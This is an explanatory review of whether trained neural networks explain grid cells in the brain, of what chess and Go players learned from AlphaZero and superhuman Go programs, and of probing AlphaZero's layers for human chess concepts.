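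All three reviewers also thought the article overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells are for path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone it down. One reviewer pointed out that even the receptor-removal experiment, probably the best of its kind, has other possible interpretations. This weakens the explanation somewhat, because the models show why a path integrator might use grids but can't show that the brain uses them for path integration.

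The review leaves several facts unexplained. No model yet produces all four main features of grid cells, because the two models with several modules lack cells that respond to a combination of lattice position and heading. Ordinary recurrent networks rarely develop several modules, and they update position differently from the circuit that most neuroscientists expect in the brain. In trapezoidal rooms, real lattices bend along the walls, and in three dimensions a grid cell's firing spots look scattered. Within a module, a cell fires more strongly at some spots than at others, and the lattices differ slightly in angle and spacing. One reviewer wondered whether the existence of several modules needs a separate theory. Dorrell and Whittington replied that their theory was the simplest available and that they could be wrong.

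### Would networks have predicted grid cells?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete think it highly improbable that anyone would have predicted grid cells from networks trained to track position before Hafting and colleagues found them. Someone running the sweep in 2004 would have seen thousands of accurate networks, mostly without lattices, and had no reason to prefer the few with them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is weaker evidence than prediction, because networks have so many parameters that it is not very surprising when they can be made to reproduce a known result.

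Other networks would have been a mixed guide for a researcher in 2004. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* integrates paths without grid cells, and would have pointed to place cells instead. Wang and colleagues got both kinds of cell in their network, whose prediction task is closer to an animal's situation than copying simulated place cells is. Over ten runs with different random seeds, however, an average of 30 of its 2,048 units were grid-like (standard deviation 19) and 299 were place-like (standard deviation 5). The researcher could hardly have missed the place cells, but might have dismissed the grid-like units as accidents because they were few and their number varied greatly from run to run.

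Theorists working without trained networks came closer. Dorrell and Whittington note that Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed a periodic code for position before anyone had discovered grid cells, although their lattice was square. Later hand-built models of grid cells implied that two cells in a module should keep the same relationship in every room and even during sleep, and experiments confirmed this. More recently, *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* proved that if the order in which cells fire must identify the animal's path, their firing has to repeat across space. It also proved that the simplest solution, with seven cells, is a hexagonal lattice.

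The objective in *Actionable Neural Representations* leads to several hexagonal modules, and someone could have written it down without having seen a grid cell. Nobody did, so this result is not a prediction in the historical sense. But the same approach has implications its designers did not build in. Dorrell and Whittington report that it predicts small angles between the lattices of successive modules, and that these angles match measurements in animals, including some that Lykken and colleagues released in 2025.

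## Whether the networks work the way the brain does

A rate map shows where a unit is active, but not how the network updates that activity. Two circuits could have the same maps but compute position differently. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, grid maps had similar grid scores and spacings even when the underlying circuits had different geometries. A trained network with perfectly hexagonal maps might therefore track position in a way the brain doesn't. To find out, researchers have to examine how the cells act together and what stops working without them.

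### Pushing a bump of activity

The leading account of the brain's method is the continuous attractor network, a model that theorists built by hand. In the easiest case to follow, which is heading, the network could be a ring of 36 neurons, one for every 10 degrees of the compass. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the others, so the ring settles into a single bump of activity whose position represents the animal's heading. The bump stays where it is when there is no input, which gives the network a memory.

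Moving the bump takes two more sets of neurons, one for right turns and one for left turns. The right-turn neuron for 90 degrees receives input from the ring's 90-degree neuron and sends output to the ring's 100-degree neuron. When the animal turns right, the right-turn neurons become more active than the left-turn neurons, and the bump moves along the ring. Theorists proposed this circuit in the 1990s, and Dorrell and Whittington report that experimenters have since confirmed it, notably in the fruit fly.

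To represent position, the model replaces the ring with a sheet of neurons. In a simple version, opposite edges of the sheet are joined, so a bump that leaves on one side returns on the other. As the animal crosses a room, the bump passes over the same neuron at regular intervals, so the neuron's rate map is a lattice. The cells that push the bump respond to a combination of lattice position and heading. Each receives input from grid cells with the same lattice and sends output to grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in its preferred direction.

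The entorhinal cortex contains such combined cells. Dorrell and Whittington cite *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that these cells' connections, estimated from spike timing, match the shifted pattern in the model. The same study reported that grid-cell activity sweeps alternately to the left and right. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* reproduces these sweeps with an attractor network in which heading cells drive the combined cells, but the network also needs a rhythmic input and neurons that become less responsive after firing.

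### The torus in recordings

The attractor model also predicts that the possible states of a grid module's joint activity form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A module's activity repeats whenever the animal moves one lattice spacing along a lattice axis, so it depends only on where the animal is within one rhombus-shaped tile of the lattice. When the animal crosses into the next tile, the activity continues as if the animal had re-entered the same tile from the opposite side. This is equivalent to joining both pairs of opposite sides of the rhombus, which gives a torus.

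Testing this required recording many grid cells at once. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats using probes with many recording sites, and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. If a module has 149 recorded cells, their firing rates at any moment are 149 numbers, which give one point in a 149-dimensional space. Over a whole session these points form a cloud, and the test depends on the cloud's shape.

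Gardner and colleagues reduced each cloud to six dimensions and counted its holes. Their method replaces every point with a ball and lets the balls grow until they all overlap. Accidental gaps between points close quickly, while real holes last over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this combination while the rats foraged in an open box, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

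A torus in the activity of a foraging rat's grid cells is not strong evidence of an attractor, because cells that share a lattice should produce a torus however they got their lattices. The torus also depends on the timing of the spikes. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025) found that shifting spikes at random by roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but barely changed the grid scores. The paper attributes this to oscillations in the cells' firing and supports the explanation with a model of independent cells. If unconnected cells can form a torus, finding one doesn't show that the cells are connected as the attractor model requires.

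Gardner and colleagues' other results are harder to explain without such connections. On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained. Most cells also kept their places on it. Between the box and the track, a cell's preferred place on the torus shifted by about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. The torus was also present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rat was not moving and had no landmarks. Attractor models predict this because the connections keep the cells' activity on the torus whatever the input. In a feedforward model like Dordek's, each cell gets its lattice from its own inputs, so there is no reason for the cells to stay coordinated during sleep.

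Mouse recordings provide further evidence that running moves the activity around the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* analysed grid cell recordings from a mouse running on a wheel with its head fixed. Although the mouse stayed in place, the activity still travelled across the torus, mostly in one direction.

### Which units do the tracking

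Sorscher and colleagues found the same structure in their trained recurrent network. The network could hold many activity patterns steady for a long time without input, and these patterns formed a torus in the six dimensions where they varied most. When the simulated animal moved by one lattice spacing, the activity across all 4,096 units returned only approximately to its starting point, because many irregular units were active alongside the grid-like ones.

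The trained network's connections were less tidy than those in the hand-built model. When Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a sheet according to the shifts of their lattices, the outgoing connections of single units showed no clear pattern. Only the average over all units showed excitation nearby and inhibition further away. A typical hand-built network has four groups of units whose connections are shifted in four directions, but in the trained network the shifts formed one group centred on zero. Even so, during a movement the units together pushed the activity in the right direction. Sorscher and colleagues concluded that the trained network follows the principles of the hand-built models, but only collectively.

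Their ablations also seemed to support this. Silencing the units with the highest grid scores made tracking significantly worse, while silencing those with the lowest scores had little effect.

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same architecture. They trained it in three environments that differed only in the preferred locations of the simulated place cells, and sorted the hidden units into 18 clusters. Three clusters, with 604 units in all, jointly formed a torus that persisted in every environment. But the rate maps of these units mostly showed parallel bands rather than hexagons. Only 56 of them were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

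Schøyen and colleagues removed units ten at a time, by setting all their incoming weights to zero, and measured the position error at the end of 20-step walks. Removing units with high grid scores did about as much harm as removing units at random. Removing the band-like units did much more harm. After 200 of them were gone, the network had lost almost all its ability to track position, and the torus, which survived the removal of 200 random units, had broken down.

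When Schøyen and colleagues removed grid-like units, the error stayed almost flat as the walk went on. If those units added up movements, removing them should have made the error grow over time. The result suggests that they help to turn an existing estimate of position into place-cell activity. That fits the theory that hexagonal patterns are a good way to build this activity, which is the readout target.

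These ablations are hard to reconcile with Sorscher's. Part of the difference is that Sorscher's group compared high-scoring units with low-scoring ones, while Schøyen's group compared them with random and band-like ones. But a band looks different after a 60-degree rotation, so band-like units should have low grid scores. Removing the lowest-scoring units in Sorscher's network should therefore have removed some of the units that Schøyen's group found essential. The number of environments or of units removed might matter. Schøyen's group also kept the settings that Sorscher's group had used, and acknowledges that the torus is probably sensitive to them.

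*Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues, 2021) reports another set of ablations, which had hardly any effect. Removing up to about a quarter of the units in one layer of two networks with learned gates lowered performance by at most 4%. Removing strongly grid-like units did no more harm than removing the same number of irregular ones, but with a looser definition of grid-like, the two networks gave opposite results. The role of grid-like units seems to depend on the architecture, so it is risky to infer their role in the brain from any single network.

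### Two one-dimensional integrators

Band-like units can form a torus because the activity of each set of parallel bands depends on only one number, the animal's phase within a cycle, which follows a loop. Two sets of bands in different directions give two loops, which together make a torus. The shape of the joint activity therefore doesn't show whether the cells have hexagonal maps.

Bands could also produce the hexagons. Suppose the bands repeat every 80 cm, with one set measuring movement to the east and another measuring movement in a direction 60 degrees to the north of east. When the animal runs 20 cm east, the phase of the first set advances by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The phase of the second advances by only 45 degrees, since the animal has moved just 10 cm in that direction. The phase of a third set, another 60 degrees round, changes by 45 − 90 = −45 degrees, so the network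 can work it out from the other two. Adding the three sets together gives a hexagonal lattice. The network therefore only has to track movement in two directions, and can form the hexagons from the result.

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in a trained network. They cut the connections between groups of units to trace how information flowed. Velocity went first to the band cells, which worked with the grid cells to update position, and the grid cells output the result. They also built a circuit by hand in which band cells form one-dimensional attractors, much like the ring for heading, and feed into grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington accept this as an explanation of Schøyen's ablations. They describe the network as breaking the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones,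 after which a training target that favours grids creates the grid cells from the bands.

This differs from the circuit that most neuroscientists expect in the brain, where grid cells hold the estimate of position and cells tuned to both lattice position and heading update it. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network shown to use that circuit, and they call the discrepancy an open question. Chu and colleagues go further and conclude that their result challenges the view of grid cells as the main integrators of velocity. A trained network can suggest that possibility, but the spike-timing evidence for the shifted connections comes from animals and favours the conventional circuit. The receptor-removal experiment described earlier also suggests, though not conclusively, that grid cells matter for path integration. Schøyen and colleagues propose testing this more directly by silencing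 particular types of cell in animals and measuring how well the animals track their position.

### Predicting recorded neurons

Most neurons in the entorhinal cortex are not grid cells, border cells or any other named type. Nayebi and colleagues asked whether trained networks could also account for these irregular neurons. They used recordings of 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in a box one metre wide.

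To find out how well any model could do, the researchers first predicted the rate maps of each mouse's neurons from those of the other mice. Pairing each neuron with its single best match in another animal captured only about half of the variation. A weighted sum of several neurons did much better, with a median correlation above 0.8 when the weights were fitted on a random 20% of the positions on the floor and tested on the other 80%. Irregular neurons were as predictable from one animal to another as grid cells were, so their maps are not simply noise.

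Nayebi and colleagues then used each network's hidden units, instead of neurons from other mice, to predict a mouse's neurons. The best network had gates, nonnegative activations and a place-cell target, and it came close to the between-animal ceiling. Trained networks predicted reliably better than untrained ones, and place-cell targets gave better predictions than coordinates. A model made almost entirely of grid cells predicted the grid cells reasonably well but most other neurons poorly. The best network also reached 90% when it had learned in a larger arena than the one the mice used. On recordings from mice running along a virtual track, it reached 82%, and it came close to the ceiling when it was also given the positions of the visual cues.

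The same network helped reinterpret an experiment in rats. Entorhinal neurons had changed their maps when a reward was available, but rats also take different paths when heading for a reward. A network trained only on random walks predicted the neurons' activity much better when Nayebi and colleagues changed its movements to match those paths. They suggest that the change in movement may account for a substantial part of the apparent effect of reward.

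These predictions are impressive but are a poor test of mechanism. Sorscher and colleagues made a similar comparison with 778 entorhinal neurons from rats and added a control without any network. They generated random maps with the same average activity and relationships between pairs of positions as the recorded neurons, but no other structure. The random maps predicted the neurons about as well as another animal's neurons did. Banino's network, whose grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed noise, also predicted the neurons about as well as Sorscher's network did.

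The random maps had an advantage, because Sorscher and colleagues gave them statistics copied from the recordings. A network trained only on simulated walks had to develop similar statistics without copying them from the recordings, which is an achievement. But a model that can't track position at all can reach the ceiling, so a network's high score doesn't show that it tracks position the way the brain does.

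### Tori in rat pups

Schøyen's network was trained on tens of millions of short walks, but rat pups have toroidal grid-cell activity before they can walk. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, a March 2026 preprint by Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, reports recordings from large groups of entorhinal neurons in pups. Toroidal activity appeared as early as the tenth day after birth, before the pups' eyes and ears opened and before they walked on four legs or explored. Ring-shaped activity, as expected from heading cells, was already detectable on the ninth day. The toroidal networks were separate modules from the beginning.

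The pups began to explore at about 15 or 16 days. Their internal maps then gradually aligned with landmarks, and by three weeks individual cells had stable, periodic firing spots. Guardamagna and colleagues conclude that the brain sets up the maps before experience anchors them to the outside world. This rules out practice at navigation as a source of the early connections, although spontaneous activity in the first ten days could still help shape them.

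This rules out the idea that grid cells develop in a young animal as they do in the trained networks, with the animal moving around, making mistakes about its position and correcting them. It also weakens Cueva and Wei's comparison between the order in which units appeared during training and the order in which cells mature in rats. Grid maps may mature late because an already built network takes time to anchor to a room.

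A more realistic learning rule doesn't solve this problem. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) obtains grid cells with predictive coding, which is closer to how neurons might learn than the usual backpropagation through time. But the pups have had no practice to learn from, whatever the rule.

The better defence is that training stands in for evolution. Over many generations, animals that tracked their position well could have left more offspring, and selection could have favoured genes that wire up a good circuit before birth or soon after. Gradient descent would be a convenient way to find such a circuit. Sorscher and colleagues describe grid cells as possibly "evolution's answer" to a computational question, and write that they did not intend training by backpropagation as a model of an animal's development. The early torus fits this interpretation quite well, since an evolved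 circuit should be present before the animal needs it.

But if training represents evolution, modellers can't also count it as a success when the stages of training resemble the stages of a young animal's development. This defence also doesn't explain why training produced band cells where the brain seems to use cells tuned to both position and heading. Evolution had to work with particular kinds of neurons and grow the circuit from a genome, and a standard recurrent network has neither restriction.

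### Grid and place cells from one task

The sensory-prediction network that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026 has some of these biological restrictions and does not use the disputed place-cell target. It makes its predictions from incomplete, noisy observations and the animal's own turns and speed. Each unit can only excite or only inhibit the others, as is usual for neurons, and 80% are excitatory. Place-like units develop mainly in the half of the network that receives outside input, while most grid-like units develop in the half that receives input only from other units.

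The restrictions on the units seem to affect whether grid-like units appear. When Wang and colleagues allowed each unit to have both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let training adjust each unit's constant, no grid-like units passed the usual test. These comparisons would be worth repeating with many random seeds, since the count varies a good deal between runs of the unchanged network. Grid-like units still appeared when the network received no information about its own movement, presumably because it could infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

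The network also reproduces several findings that Wang and colleagues did not train it to match. In a maze of narrow parallel corridors, its grid patterns broke into pieces, as they do in rodents, and recovered after the simulated animal returned to the open room. When a corridor connected two rooms, each room at first had its own lattice, but with further training some units developed a single lattice across both. In three dimensions, the firing spots were regular only locally, as in flying bats. The model also predicts that place cells will keep their firing spots in the corridor maze while the grid patterns break up. Like most of the earlier networks, it developed only one module.

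Place-like units emerged before grid-like ones, which Wang and colleagues compare with the order in rodents. The pup recordings complicate this comparison because, although grid maps of a room mature after place maps, the torus appears before the animals have explored any room. The other matches also concern where cells fire. Ablating the grid-like units would show whether they track movement in this network or, like those in Schøyen's, mainly help read out a position that other units have computed.

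## What AlphaZero's games taught players of chess and Go

Chess players began learning from AlphaZero well before anyone examined its network. DeepMind did not release the program, so players had to work out its strategies from the published games.

### The matches against Stockfish

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute per move. They ran Stockfish on 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation) with a one-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed.

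Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to most of these conditions in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, but the fixed time per move prevented this. He also said that the version was a year old, that nobody had properly tested it with so many threads, and that the hash table was too small for that many. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored library of opening moves, though he doubted that one would have changed the winner.

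*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported a new match of 1,000 games that met most of these objections. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. Its hash table was 32 gigabytes, according to the chess writer Albert Silver in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

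Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to about 57%. On chess's Elo scale, which converts expected scores into rating differences, its lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. But it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth as much time. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, so the score doesn't show exactly how much of the lead came from better chess knowledge.

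### How AlphaZero played

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). Sadler said in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the new match, that the program kept its own pieces active while restricting its opponent's. It would also give up material early in the game for advantages that appeared much later.

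One chapter of the book covers how AlphaZero often pushed its rook's pawn, the pawn that starts at the edge of the board in front of a rook, towards the enemy king. Pawns capture diagonally forward, so a white pawn on h6 attacks g7, a square next to where Black's king usually stands after castling.

The book also found that AlphaZero valued free squares around its own king more than traditional engines did. Nielsen (2019), in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, points out that checkmate leaves the losing king with nowhere to go, so a program that usually wins will tend to have the freer king late in the game, whatever its preferences. Statistics from the opening are more informative, and they showed the same preference.

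AlphaZero used several of these strategies in one of the ten games DeepMind published in 2017. It had White and was a pawn behind by move 8. In return, its pieces quickly became active, and on move 22 a rook settled on f6, deep in Black's half of the board. Between moves 31 and 42, AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn from h3 to h6.

On move 44 Stockfish's queen took a second pawn. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated to h8, in the corner beside its own king. Two moves later AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which left it behind by 21 points of material to 25. On move 49 it put its other rook on f6 and shut the queen in. The queen could now only move to g7, where AlphaZero's pawn on h6 would capture it, or take the rook, which AlphaZero's queen protected. After Stockfish's reply, its king couldn't move either.

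Black's extra material was therefore of little use. Not counting Black's trapped queen, White led 21 to 16 in material. AlphaZero brought up another pawn to protect the rook, and by move 56 none of Black's remaining pawns could move. Stockfish gave up its queen for the rook and resigned four moves later.

The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish had rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before the game turned against it. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas (2022) explains that older engines often overvalued extra material when the opponent's compensation was slow to take effect. AlphaZero trained only against itself, so it can't have learned to exploit this weakness. But its most admired games were wins against an opponent with it, so its sacrifices may look sounder than they would against other opponents.

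The choice of games also influenced AlphaZero's reputation for aggression. Nielsen says the first ten games did much to create that reputation, although he thinks the later ones support it too. He also notes that AlphaZero often played the Berlin Defence as Black, an opening known for being solid. AlphaZero trained only to get good results, and people described its play as aggressive afterwards.

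### Old ideas and new moves

The advance of the rook's pawn was, in Doknjas's words, "not at all new", but newer engines rated it more highly than older ones had. In Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen likewise counts the renewed respect for openings popular in the early twentieth century, such as the Queen's Gambit, as a revision of earlier opinion. AlphaZero also chose the Anti-Moscow Gambit, in which White gives up a pawn for long-term pressure. That gambit had been fashionable at the 2007 world championship, and AlphaZero's contribution was pushing the rook's pawn earlier than players had then.

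Some individual moves do seem to have been new. In one of the book's experiments, AlphaZero had to play Black from a known opening position in which players usually moved a knight on move 10. It sacrificed a pawn instead. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, used the idea against Wesley So in 2019 and drew, which counted as a win for Black under the tie-break rules. Nielsen warns that AlphaZero had rated the position as bad for Black and that the sacrifice was only the best move available. AlphaZero's choice of the move is therefore not a reason to play the opening as Black.

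### What changed in elite chess

Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had "become a very different player in terms of style", and credited both AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts and so was well placed to know where his ideas came from, gives examples from that year. Against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn to h6 while a pawn behind. Against Levon Aronian, he castled on the side where his king looked exposed but had four free squares, while Aronian's had two. Nielsen chose these examples, and both games were draws, so they show that Carlsen adopted the ideas but not that the ideas improved his results.

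The economists González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta made a stronger claim in 2022, describing their study of elite players as the first causal evidence that a program trained without human games had produced new ideas for people. They found that at least Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, had adopted them. Cowen accepted that there were some new ideas, but he thought they had little effect on the quality of play and doubted that they explained much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019. One player's results can't easily settle this, since Carlsen was also working with Dubov and preparing with other engines.

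Neural-network methods greatly improved free chess engines in the autumn of 2020. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found that the monthly draw rate in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points by the end of 2021, while the distribution of ratings had hardly changed. Players may still have improved, because ratings depend on results against other rated players and stay the same if everyone improves equally.

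Fewer mistakes by both players could explain the increase in draws, since most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. But players could also draw more often because they have memorized safer openings, and the pandemic disrupted tournaments in the same period. The result concerns neural-network engines in general, so it doesn't show what AlphaZero's own ideas contributed.

People can also improve with a program without learning any new ideas from it. *Training With AI* found that early chess computers helped players by serving as practice opponents when human partners were scarce. To show that people learned ideas from a program, researchers need to examine the moves themselves.

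### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

There is better evidence of this kind from Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and according to Scientific American, players gained access to detailed data on the system's moves in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared professional play before and after these events. The study covered more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

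To judge each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human move was

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 48%, the quality is 96%.

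Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the tenth made a new sequence, the score was 50. Games that departed from known play earlier therefore scored higher.

Move quality changed relatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped, after falling for decades as the growing collection of past games made it harder to play something new early in a game.

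The researchers then compared new moves with familiar ones, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. After superhuman programs arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points and new moves by about 1.11. On average, new moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before the programs arrived, and were only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

These figures depend on KataGo's evaluations. If professionals copied the style of similar programs, KataGo would rate their moves more highly even where that style was no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary positions. But the measure may partly reflect agreement with a particular kind of program.

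### Did the players only memorize moves?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorizing the programs' moves without understanding them. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorized sequence would no longer help. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence.

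The researchers also checked whether the apparent novelty came from the programs. New moves began to appear earlier even when they counted only those that KataGo would not have chosen. They then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection and dated them just before the change, so that human copies of these sequences would no longer count as new. This hardly affected the rise in novelty.

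These tests make pure copying of whole sequences unlikely, but they don't rule out subtler kinds of memorization. A player can learn a program's second-best move, which would count as different from the program's choice. Go players also memorize patterns for one corner of the board and can use them even when the whole-board position is new. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorization can't be the sole explanation, and leave open whether the greater novelty caused the better play.

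Memorization is even harder to rule out in chess, because elite players prepare their openings with engines and rarely reveal which positions they have studied. A better test is to give players positions they have not seen before, as the study with four grandmasters did.

### Using AlphaZero to compare rules

Researchers also used AlphaZero to study chess under changed rules. Normally it takes years to find out whether a new rule favours one side, because strong players first have to learn how to play under it. According to chess24, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had once discussed several changes with companions, including a ban on moving pawns two squares. They guessed that the ban would make the game completely even, but they had no practical way to check.

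In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues, including Kramnik, used AlphaZero to study nine variants of chess, each with a small rule change. One removed castling, another counted stalemate as a win, and others let pawns move in new ways or let players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch by playing against itself. The researchers could then compare how often games were drawn, how well White scored and how much each piece was worth. Some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess, and the values of the pieces differed between variants.

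This is a good use of a model as an instrument, because the researchers changed one rule at a time and trained a separate player for each variant. The modellers who removed individual requirements from their theories of grid cells used similar reasoning. Comparisons between variants are also safer than claims about perfect play in any one of them, because some of AlphaZero's errors should affect all the variants alike. But AlphaZero plays only against itself in these games. If it never finds a strong plan for Black under some rule, it will overrate White's chances, and self-play won't reveal the error. Testing predictions about human games also requires people to play the variants.

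### Positions that superhuman Go programs misjudge

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wrote in *Science* that AlphaZero's "style reflects the truth", as Albert Silver quotes him. He reasoned that most programs inherit their programmers' prejudices, whereas AlphaZero programs itself. Anicker (2025) draws on 271 hours of chess commentary to describe how superhuman engines have changed who has authority in the professional game.

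*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a reason for caution about KataGo, which Shin and colleagues had used as their judge. It describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo. The program exploited an error in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a closed ring, which it treats as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million steps per move, so more calculation did not fix the error. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs too, which shows that the weakness is not limited to one network.

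KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps per move. These win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably helped, but as of 2024 it had not removed the weakness. People can easily handle the shapes that these attacks use.

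Self-play removes programmers' prejudices, but both sides of a training game can misjudge the same kind of position. Neither side then punishes the mistake, so training does little to correct it. A program's preferences are therefore most reliable in the kinds of position that it has met often and that strong, independent opponents have tested. Positions in professional Go openings are mostly of this kind, so the ring attack gives little reason to reject Shin and colleagues' main result. The altered-rules study is more vulnerable to shared errors because each variant had so few outside players to test it.

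Chess engines also have blind spots. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that players developed tactics to exploit them, though these worked less often as the engines improved. It also argues that nobody knows how close the engines are to perfect play, since the best ones were still getting stronger each season. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's opening preferences changed during training, so even a very strong program's current favourite may not be the best move. The case for advancing the rook's pawn is stronger because later engines also favour it. But some of them learned by much the same method as AlphaZero and could share its mistakes, so agreement from engines built differently is stronger evidence.

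## Human concepts, board states and look-ahead inside game-playing networks

McGrath and colleagues could study AlphaZero's network itself, including copies saved throughout its training, whereas players had only its games to learn from. Their probes found many of the concepts that players use to explain such games. But the best evidence that a network uses the information inside it comes from experiments on two other networks, one that predicts moves in the board game Othello and one from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

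### Probing every layer of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer has 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 per layer. To fit their probes, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 random games from an archive of human chess, removed duplicate positions and sampled from the rest. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sample so a probe couldn't score well by always predicting the more common answer.

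Their 116 hand-written functions check, for example, whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Stockfish 8 supplied another 93 values, including scores for mobility, king safety and threats, and the engine's total score for the position. The researchers chose this old version so they could compare their results with what Sadler and Regan had written about AlphaZero's games in *Game Changer*.

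For a numerical concept, the probe minimizes

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

As before, z is the list of activations in one layer and c is the value of the concept. The first part is the average squared error over N positions. The second part penalizes large weights and makes most of them exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its training positions.

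The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy scores 0.8 and coin-flipping scores 0.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept, every layer and every saved version of the network. They graphed each concept's scores by layer and training step, in what they call what–when–where plots. Two edges of each plot serve as controls, because layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is the untrained network. The positions and the fitting method stayed the same throughout, so any rise in the score had to come from changes in the network. As another control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

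### Concepts that probed well and badly

In many of the plots, the score is low for the raw board and the untrained network, and it stays low until about 32,000 training steps. In later versions of the network, it rises quickly over the first layers and levels off by about the tenth. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation passed 0.75 after ten layers at 64,000 steps and stayed above that level in later versions. That is high, given that programmers wrote the evaluation formula by hand and AlphaZero was not trained on it.

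The probes also did well at predicting whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or faces a threat of checkmate in one move. The score for checkmate threats kept rising through the whole network. Such a threat depends on what the opponent could do next, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even without its tree search.

The probes did badly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. Scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout, and pawn concepts were especially likely to score low. The probes also did relatively poorly on Stockfish's overall score for threats, although they could detect particular threats.

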